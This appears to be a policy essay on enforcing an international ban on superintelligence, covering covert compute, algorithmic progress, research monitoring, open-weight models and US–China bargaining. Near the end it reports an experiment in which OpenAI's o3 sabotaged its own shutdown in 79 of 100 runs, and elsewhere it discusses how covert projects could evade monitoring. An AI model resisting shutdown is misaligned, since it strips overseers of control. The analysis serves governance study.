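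The result depends even more on how fast the project's methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If a covert project could keep up that pace, 300,000 chips would do the equivalent of 4 × 10^28 FLOP in a little over two years, and 900,000 would do it in less than eighteen months. The estimate is as long as a decade mainly because it assumes that the project improves its methods slowly.

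The AI Futures Project has reasons for that assumption. In its scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research and development. The legal projects therefore have about 200 times as much computing power for research, so the covert one can't test nearly as many ideas. It could copy the legal projects' ideas instead, so Plan A raises AI capability mainly by adding chips, which leaves fewer new methods to copy. But Plan A also requires companies to publish the research behind their models, to stop any one of them from getting too powerful, and the covert project could use that research too.

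The estimate also assumes that nobody suddenly finds a much better design that needs little computing power. When the commenter asked about this, the reply was that such discoveries have been rare and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. That is reasonable for any given year but less reassuring over a decade, especially if the project has AIs doing research around the clock.

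Whether a covert project's lead is decisive also depends on how capable legal AI is. In Plan A, both superpowers would have AI systems as good as top human experts by the mid-2030s, so a covert project would have to beat those. Under the MIRI draft, legal AI would stay roughly where it was when the agreement began, so a much smaller project could gain a dangerous lead. Supporters of a complete halt therefore can't rely on the decade figure.

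The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this estimate is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that better analysis should be fairly easy. The most valuable improvement would be a range of dates for different amounts of stolen knowledge, since the estimate assumes that a covert project can't steal a model from a registered site. Plan A tries to prevent such theft by keeping the sites' outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, and by searching people for storage devices. If somebody got the weights out anyway, the covert project could skip years of training and use its hidden chips to run copies of an expert AI researcher.

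## Limiting research, released models and ordinary computers

Even if inspectors found every chip, algorithmic progress would still weaken a limit on computing each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of how fast this happens. Its formula, fitted to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, predicts a model's error from its number of weights, the amount of its training data and the year. The formula treats the better methods in newer models as equivalent to extra weights and training data. By this measure, the computing needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a fall of almost two-thirds each year.

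If the requirement falls r-fold a year, the time it takes to fall from C₁ to C₂ is

t = log(C₁ / C₂) / log r.

With the compute needed to train an equivalent model falling threefold a year, matching a model at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take only 10^22 FLOP after about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). The draft requires no approval below 10^22 FLOP, and the largest cluster it leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, can do that much computation in about 18 days. Somebody could then legally train the equivalent of today's largest permitted model in under three weeks without telling anyone. The compute needed to match Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would fall below the 10^24 limit after 5.7 years. These dates are rough, because the 95 percent interval that Ho and colleagues give for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, which puts the hundredfold fall three to eight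 years away.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says training that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, so officials must either keep extending their monitoring to smaller clusters or monitor very small ones from the start. Each year a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing, so the cost of a prohibited training run falls faster than the number of operations it requires.

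### Newer estimates

Some later estimates are close to the threefold figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, though it measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least computation that any model had used to reach each level of ability. That amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Epoch AI's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author calls the evidence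 shoddy and says the guess might be different on another day.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | Years if progress slows to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at about 10^23 FLOP | 5.7 | 57 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 42 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 20 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation for 2026 | 1.5 | 15 |
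| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate for 2023–2025 | 1.1 | 11 |

The highest rates probably wouldn't last under a ban. They measure how quickly small models catch up with big ones, which happens partly through distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with about 3 percent of its training computation. But a ban on large training runs would leave small models with only today's large models to learn from, so they might nearly match the best models of 2026 within a couple of years, then improve much more slowly.

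Progress in methods may also depend on large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about a sixth as much computing at 10^15 FLOP and a twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10^16, so the benefit grew with the size of the run. For very small models, ten years of better methods may have saved less computing than ten years of better chips. If this pattern holds, a cap on the size of training runs also reduces the gains from new methods. However, the researchers ran no experiments above 10^18 FLOP, and the 2.23-fold figure in the table extrapolates their results by five powers of ten.

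### Whether progress would fall as much as effort

The table's last column shows what happens if a ban cuts research to 10 percent of its former level and progress slows in proportion. The computing needed would fall by about 10 percent each year instead of threefold (3^0.1 is about 1.12, and 1/1.12 is about 0.9), so the 4.2 years would become 42.

Progress could slow even more than that, because good ideas get harder to find. Economists describe this with a number called the returns to research. If it is one, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency. A hundredfold gain would then take 99 times as much research as everybody had done before the ban, compared with nine times as much if the returns are two. If all past research equals two years of work at today's pace (an invented figure), a field a tenth of today's size would need 180 years to do nine times as much. Epoch AI reports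 estimates of the returns both above and below one, all very uncertain.

But cutting the number of researchers by 90 percent might reduce discoveries by much less than 90 percent. Competing companies keep their methods secret, so their researchers often duplicate each other's work. The researchers who defied a ban might also be unusually committed, or work for a government that gave them plenty of chips. And counting researchers leaves out AI systems that do research, which may soon matter more than all these other factors.

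### Restrictions on research

For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. They would stop research that advances toward superintelligence and research that would help people escape monitoring, such as ways to train one model across many scattered sites. Scher, the lead drafter, examines how governments could check compliance in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), but leaves aside exactly which research to ban.

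Tracking chips alone won't reveal most research into better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) examined 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight chips of a 2016 design, and their published experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could repeat them all in less than two hours.

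Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments, so the true amount of computation was higher, but researchers short of chips would also waste fewer operations. The count covers only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that has since become so important. Excluding ideas that needed almost no computation, the FLOP used to develop each idea grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the typical improvement in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A chip cap might obstruct that kind of work, although it's also possible that researchers used more chips simply because their employers had bought more.

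Inventing a method takes less computing than finding out whether it works in a large model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. The transformer partly fits this finding, because its inventors' experiments took little computing but most of its advantage appeared in bigger models. A covert group with sixteen chips could collect promising ideas without knowing which ones would work in a large model.

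Scher lists 28 possible checks, which he sorts by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for informants, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | A small project leaves few physical traces |
| Known companies and researchers | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans, review before publication | Staff might work elsewhere or fool the reviewing AI |
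| Registered chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods and for models doing banned research | Unregistered chips escape the checks |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Keeping AI that can do AI research, and the methods for building it, from spreading | Some secrets are short enough to remember |

Scher considers informants and ordinary intelligence work the most useful tools against covert projects. One model for paying informants is the American securities regulator, which gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For known companies, he prefers automated code review, which could alert a human only when it found something suspicious. He also wants inspectors to look for unfamiliar methods in any training on registered chips, so that a group that secretly found a better method couldn't try it on a big registered cluster without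 revealing it to them.

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter, though the number could range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Authorities could keep track of tens of thousands of people, but screening them all would produce many false accusations. Suppose 100 out of 50,000 researchers were breaking the law, and a lie detector flagged 80 percent of the guilty and 10 percent of the innocent. It would flag 80 guilty people and 4,990 innocent ones. Real lie detectors may be less accurate, and Scher suggests using them only to prompt further investigation.

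He guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. The guess is plausible for private industry, because a listed company can't secretly spend billions of dollars on an illegal laboratory, and investors would leave once the work became a crime. It is much less convincing for a government that secretly broke the agreement, because that government would pay the researchers and control the police.

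### When AI does the research

AI systems already do much of the work at Anthropic, a leading AI company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the slowest step by June 2026. Anthropic's October securities filing put Claude's share of the company's code contributions above 90 percent for September. Writing code is only part of research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also has an interest in impressing investors, but even half that share would be a large change in six months.

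Once AI can do most of the research, a hidden project needs chips and a copied model more than it needs people. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could generate up to 32,000 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion active weights, assuming two operations per active weight for each token. That is enough to run about 3,200 copies at ten tokens a second each. Real systems would run fewer, perhaps several times fewer, and those copies would leave no chips free for experiments. Still, the cluster could hold the equivalent of a big research department, and the AI copies would not report the project to a whistleblower hotline.

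How much this would speed up progress depends on whether a lack of ideas or a lack of computing holds researchers back more. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* in which AI improves itself and only the supply of computing limits the pace. Nobody has published enough evidence to say how tight that limit would be. Epoch AI's review predicts a strong limit but gives about a 15 percent chance that, after automation, software would improve by a factor of 100,000 in a year. At that speed, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take less than five months, and the table's last column would be irrelevant.

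Scher suggests several responses. Companies could screen what users ask a model to do, or registered chips could run only models that inspectors had approved. Developers of new models could have to keep code below 5 percent of the training data and show that the model does badly on tests of AI research. These requirements would make new models much worse at programming, one of the main things customers buy them for, and would not affect capable models that already exist. Monitoring AI systems does have an advantage over monitoring researchers, because fewer people would object to reading an AI's every word.

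### Secrecy, openness and free speech

Plan A requires companies to publish their methods and lets governments decide which ones are too dangerous to use, which is almost the opposite of a secrecy law. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains the appeal in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." Openness lets outsiders judge the risks, and it gives companies less reason to race for a discovery they'll have to share.

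Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that any government that abandoned the agreement could adopt a growing library of banned methods all at once. Forethought would start by stopping the growth of computing and letting software improve slowly. In a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, a supporter of a similar plan thinks that tight limits on computing could gain 15 to 30 years on their own. The drawback of letting software improve is that better software, unlike data centres, leaks to covert projects.

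Another participant in that discussion wants criminal penalties for spreading new AI methods, because much of modern AI builds on freely published papers, including the one that introduced the transformer. The AI Futures Project's side replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to assess AI's dangers. Another problem is that if only the American and Chinese governments knew a very efficient method, each could run it secretly and neither could be sure that the other hadn't.

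Nuclear research is the main precedent for secrecy. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is classified as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call this "born secret". The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets officials stop publication of patent applications that threaten national security.

Secrecy did some good even before those laws. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues held back their finding that very pure graphite could control a chain reaction. German physicists tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite wouldn't work, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Soviet spies then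 obtained much of the design. Secrecy slowed the spread of the bomb, but the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium slowed it more. A leaked AI method is easier to use than a leaked bomb design, because anyone with the chips can try it the same day.

American courts would probably resist a broad ban on publishing AI research. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration block newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a federal judge did block *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government can treat nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created. Mathematics that improves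 a chatbot would be harder to suppress than a bomb design because it has many harmless uses. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

Congress would have more room to regulate experiments than papers, because running a forbidden program on sixteen chips is an act, even if describing the program is speech. The government can also hold people to promises of secrecy. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review before publication. Congress could attach similar terms to government jobs and contracts, though a court might object if Congress made every AI researcher give up the right to publish. The most defensible American law would ban certain experiments and protect secrets inside laboratories, while leaving independent theorists free to publish. Such a law would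 be less effective if the next big advance doesn't need experiments.

### Models that nobody can recall

The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Most open-weight models are Chinese, and after Plan A came out in 2026, Astral Codex Ten expected them to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. If a ban took governments a year to negotiate, then by the time it began anyone might be able to download a model as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic had chosen not to release to the public.

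People also keep improving models after their release. According to studies that Epoch AI cites, techniques applied after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools or reason at length, have often improved performance as much as multiplying the training computation by 5 to 30 would have. These techniques usually need far less computation than the original training, so people could apply many of them without exceeding the MIRI draft's approval threshold. Users can also remove a developer's safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

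Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 and leave existing ones alone. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody would search people's computers for old models, because the ban would fall on the few large companies that could afford to train new ones. The blogger considers the ban a real loss of freedom, but thinks companies might have stopped releasing such models by then anyway. Training a recent open-weight model costs over $100 million, and if a 2030 model costs $10 billion, few companies will want to give it away. Governments may also restrict open-weight models sooner over security concerns. The US government temporarily banned Claude Fable this year over fears of hacking and terrorism, then let it return with extra safeguards, which nobody can enforce on an open-weight model.

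The ban would stop the models that can't be recalled from getting much more powerful, which is the most any law can do at that point. It wouldn't affect models released between now and 2030. If those include models that can do most AI research, a covert project will already be able to use them for its research. Theft would have the same effect as release, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how well companies protect the weights they keep private.

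A ban on open-weight models would also give a few companies and governments more control over what AI will say and do. Plan A tries to prevent this by making companies publish their methods and by sharing computing power among countries. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Astral Codex Ten is less confident, because a government could pass the ban without the rules that spread power.

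### Whether personal computers would need control

Togelius (2023) argues in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* that effective regulation would require an authority to monitor all personal computing and stop whatever it considered advanced AI. He reasons that current AI systems mostly rely on multiplying large tables of numbers, which any laptop can do, and that nobody knows what the next important method will look like. If a law restricts one method, he expects researchers to get the same result with another. He calls the prospect of such control "draconian and an absolute nightmare", and he doesn't believe that AI threatens humanity.

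His argument is weaker against a cap on computing than against a ban on a particular design, because the cap applies whatever method people use. Ordinary devices are also very poorly suited to training frontier models. Plan A estimates that training one would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. These devices would have to exchange data over home internet connections. Even with AI chips, the largest successful training run spread across different places has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Astral Codex Ten adds that no government could recruit that many devices in secret.

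That reassurance holds only if methods don't improve. If the world has about 8 billion phones and computers, 5 to 10 percent is 400 to 800 million. After a hundredfold fall in the computing needed, which takes 4.2 years at the threefold annual rate, the number needed would be 4 to 8 million. Criminals have secretly controlled networks of millions of hijacked computers. Slow connections would still make training on them extremely difficult, but an attempt would no longer be obvious.

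Gaming hardware is a nearer concern than phones. Astral Codex Ten says that a device costing less than $40,000 doesn't contain a chip like the H100, which is true but leaves out powerful graphics cards. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that high-end cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips, which are only about three times faster at training large models. About fifty gaming cards might therefore roughly match the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft permits. A limit that excluded these cards would leave a large loophole, while one that included them would require some of their suppliers, though probably not gamers, to keep records.

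A single gaming card with a third of an H100's speed could do about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Ignoring its small memory, the card could train the equivalent of Grok 4 by running continuously for a year, starting about 10.6 years from now at the threefold rate or about five years from now at the tenfold rate. If research restrictions slowed progress to a tenth of its speed, these waits would grow to roughly 106 and 51 years. Superintelligence might need far more computing than Grok 4 did, which would lengthen all these waits, or a new kind of AI might need far less.

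Togelius is therefore probably right about a permanent ban that doesn't restrict research, since enforcement would eventually have to extend to ordinary computers. A ban that slowed research enough could leave ordinary computers unrestricted for decades. Supporters of strict law have to weigh the freedom of tens of thousands of researchers against that of billions of computer owners, and many would choose to restrict the researchers.

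Plan A has a fallback in case sales of phones and computers grow too fast. If the world's stock of consumer computing were on course to reach about twice today's level, governments could cap sales of ordinary chips and let companies trade the right to sell them. At current growth rates, the stock would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Manufacturers could avoid the cap by redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI. Buyers wouldn't need a licence, but they would pay more for a laptop until the new designs were ready.

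## Getting the United States and China to agree, and enforcing the ban on others

Limits on chips, research and open-weight models would fail if either the United States or China refused to apply them, because nearly all the leading AI companies are in those two countries.

### What a ban in one country would gain

If only the United States banned superintelligence, the ban would delay it until a Chinese company built it. That delay would roughly equal American companies' lead, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about six months and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, estimates at about eight. A ban in China alone would cause no delay while American companies were ahead.

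The delay could be longer than the lead, because China is further behind in computing than in models. By the Epoch AI estimates used earlier, China had about a tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. If its stock grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, it would need almost two years to grow tenfold. In a November 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The comparison fits the national estimate, but two sites can't establish the gap between the countries, since China could spread its chips over more buildings.

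Chinese companies have kept up partly by learning from American models. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a White House memorandum accusing foreign actors, mostly based in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have no newer American models to copy. But American researchers could move abroad, and Nvidia would look for other customers unless the law also banned exports. An American ban with strict export controls might gain a useful year or two for negotiating, but Scher and colleagues think a halt may need to last decades.

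### When both governments could prefer a deal

A joint ban would protect each country from the other's mistakes as well as its own. But the United States would give up a lead that it expects will bring military and economic power, and China would give up its chance to overtake the United States and would have to let in foreign inspectors. Each government will compare the deal with what it expects from racing.

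Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 units to the two countries together, the winner of a race takes everything, and the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning. Suppose also that a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The United States can then expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 units from racing, and China 0.9 × 20 = 18. If a deal removed the danger, they would have all 100 units to divide, 10 more than they can expect in total from racing. If the chance of catastrophe is p, this gain is 100p, so the countries gain from a deal only because it removes the danger.

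| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | America needs at least | China needs at least | Left to bargain over | Left if China thinks its own chance of winning is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76 | 19 | 5 | No deal possible |
| 10% | 72 | 18 | 10 | No deal possible |
| 25% | 60 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

In this example, America would accept an even split only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was at least 37.5 percent. A president who believed the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would refuse, while one who believed Christiano's estimate of about 50 percent over three years would accept. The last column shows that if the two governments are overconfident, so that their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent, they can both prefer to race even though both see a real danger.

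The numbers are invented, and military advantage is hard to divide because the second-best AI may be of little use in a war. But the example shows why persuading governments of the danger could matter more than designing better inspections.

### Plan A's offer to China

Plan A assumes that the United States would win an AI race against China. In its scenario, by 2029 the United States has a significant lead in AI capability and a computing advantage that will widen that lead. The AI Futures Project therefore expects China to accept an enforced tie, since it would otherwise lose. The agreement would give Chinese companies access to published methods and time to catch up.

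Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), replies that Washington would probably reject the terms that would attract Beijing, while Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. In his view, verification can't help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. He is right that inspections don't change who gets what. But they are still necessary, because without them neither government would believe that the other had stopped, and the danger that makes a deal worthwhile would remain.

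China might also doubt that it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other kinds of manufacturing, and that its leaders may not think an eight-month gap in AI models would be fatal. One of Plan A's writers conceded in reply that this would significantly weaken the case for China joining, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does. If both governments expect to win, though, neither has that reason to make a deal.

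Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still refuse to agree. They might prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger international one that exposed secret research and limited the Communist Party's authority.

Plan A also leaves open how the two countries would settle disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators want a ban. The president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. The critique objects that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way, and that any voting rule one superpower accepted would tend to be unacceptable to the other. Plan A's side replied that openness plus case-by-case bargaining would be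 a big improvement on the present. It probably would be, but a government asked to let a rival inspect its data centres will want to know in advance how disagreements would be settled.

According to Friedman, individual members of the AI Futures Project give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and in their analysis the agreement has about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply roughly a 2 to 8 percent chance that an agreement is reached and still working well after a decade. The plan can still be worth trying if the alternatives are worse.

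### The case against any agreement

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg think an agreement with China would be worse than none. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, they argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect that American courts would make American companies obey the agreement, but that the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't have to. They add that inspectors can't count AI as they count missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They want the United States to deny chips, chip-making tools and cloud computing to its adversaries and to develop AI as fast as possible.

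It is reasonable to worry that one side would comply and the other would not. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. But that treaty had no inspections, and the proposals for AI depend on them. The example of the model with many uses counts against regulating how people use AI. A cap on training requires inspectors to find chips, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves call hardware the most visible bottleneck. If Washington could track chips well enough to keep them from a hostile China, tracking them with China's help should be easier.

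Their alternative also does nothing about an American system that escapes control. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, and they conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is incredibly important. Denying chips to China would not make o3's American successors any safer. Their plan makes sense for a reader who fears Chinese power far more than misaligned AI. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section of the essay that contains the o3 experiment and the argument about inspections.)

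### Where the talks stood in late 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. According to Fudan University, Trump and Xi agreed to restart them when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. This was an easy goal to start with because neither government would have to limit itself.

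When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes it as unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Both leaders had rejected recent calls from within the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

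In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Their dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

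Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new restrictions would test a fragile détente. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

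In public, Xi sounds much closer to the supporters of strict law than Trump does. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI's bad elements needed careful management, but that he would not allow regulation that stifled it (Prokerala, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and always keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

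The contrast is smaller in substance. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports China's account of the September talks, which refers to jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and a global action plan that also called for sharing technology. In his economic message in Shenzhen, Xi said countries should adopt AI more widely. None of these statements proposes a limit on how capable AI may become.

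China's response to the offer of H200 chips is better evidence of what it might accept. Around the time of the May summit, the Commerce Department reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the full 750,000 would have exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Nvidia had delivered none of them by late May, and in November Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders". Fudan University explains that the American testing requirement heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that China also wants to build up its own chip industry. A government this wary of American chips will be very suspicious of American monitoring devices in its data centres. China would probably insist on devices that both countries had designed and could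 take apart.

Friedman thinks an agreement should start small, with notifications, limited access to civilian data centres, shared tests for particular dangers, and export-control relief that either side could reverse. The incident channel would fit into such a plan. The drawback is that negotiations are slow. The United States and Russia needed about a year to negotiate New START, even though it built on decades of earlier nuclear treaties, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than ten years. If Christiano is right about the next three years, a series of small steps could easily take too long.

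### Countries outside the agreement

A joint ban would still have to cover every other country that could host a large data centre. Friedman quotes Plan A's expectation that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" and objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and bargaining power. Plan A is probably right about countries that make neither chips nor chip-making equipment, because they would depend on the agreement's members for every new chip. Friedman is right about the countries that do make them, and Taiwan is the hardest case because China claims the island. A treaty that sent Chinese inspectors into Taiwanese factories would have to avoid settling who governs Taiwan.

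Under the MIRI draft agreement, members are to try trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, except in an emergency. The agreement then allows cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware, including in countries that never signed.

Export controls are the mildest of these measures and would probably be the most effective. A country that can't buy or make advanced chips can't build a large cluster, so the controls can work without threats. They would also have to cover rented computing. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies will weaken by half in five to ten years. A worldwide agreement could slow that decline, since China would no longer be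 racing to build an independent supply chain.

**Sanctions** have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of twentieth-century cases at least partly successful. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 of their claimed successes and accepted only five. Sanctions also work slowly, and a forbidden training run might be over before they took effect. They would be more useful as a threat announced in advance. They would also give countries a reason to join the agreement if non-members could not buy chips or use the best permitted models.

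**Sabotage** is faster and easier to deny. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. An attack that quietly corrupted a training run might also delay an AI project, but engineers who discovered it could resume training from an earlier copy of the model.

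### A strike on a data centre

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* explains what he meant. He imagines that North Korea, with perhaps 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He thinks diplomats should tell it, "Shut down your datacenter or it will be destroyed by conventional weapons", and the allies should carry out the threat if it refuses. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because it knows how badly that would end. He also rejects using nuclear weapons against a data centre, since an ordinary missile would be enough.

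Yudkowsky spells all this out because he thinks vague threats cause wars. He cites one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as conciliatory. Yudkowsky gives a similar account of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

North Korea could pay for such a project. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange in 2025. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the stolen money would buy about 48,000 chips, which could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 hours. Getting the chips would be harder than paying for them. Most of North Korea's trade is with China, so a Chinese government that took the agreement seriously could do more to stop the project through customs inspections than through missile strikes.

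Yudkowsky's plan requires governments to take more risk than they have taken with North Korea. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but held back, partly because a war could have devastated South Korea. North Korea then had enough plutonium for one or two bombs at most. Yudkowsky could reply that China would be on America's side this time, and that governments would accept more risk to prevent human extinction than they did to stop a reactor.

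A low training limit makes the threat of force harder to believe, though. Hardly any president would risk nuclear war to stop North Korea from training a model weaker than DeepSeek-R1, which anybody can download. The agreement would be more credible if its members responded to small violations with sanctions and seizures, and reserved force for a project that could plausibly reach the frontier.

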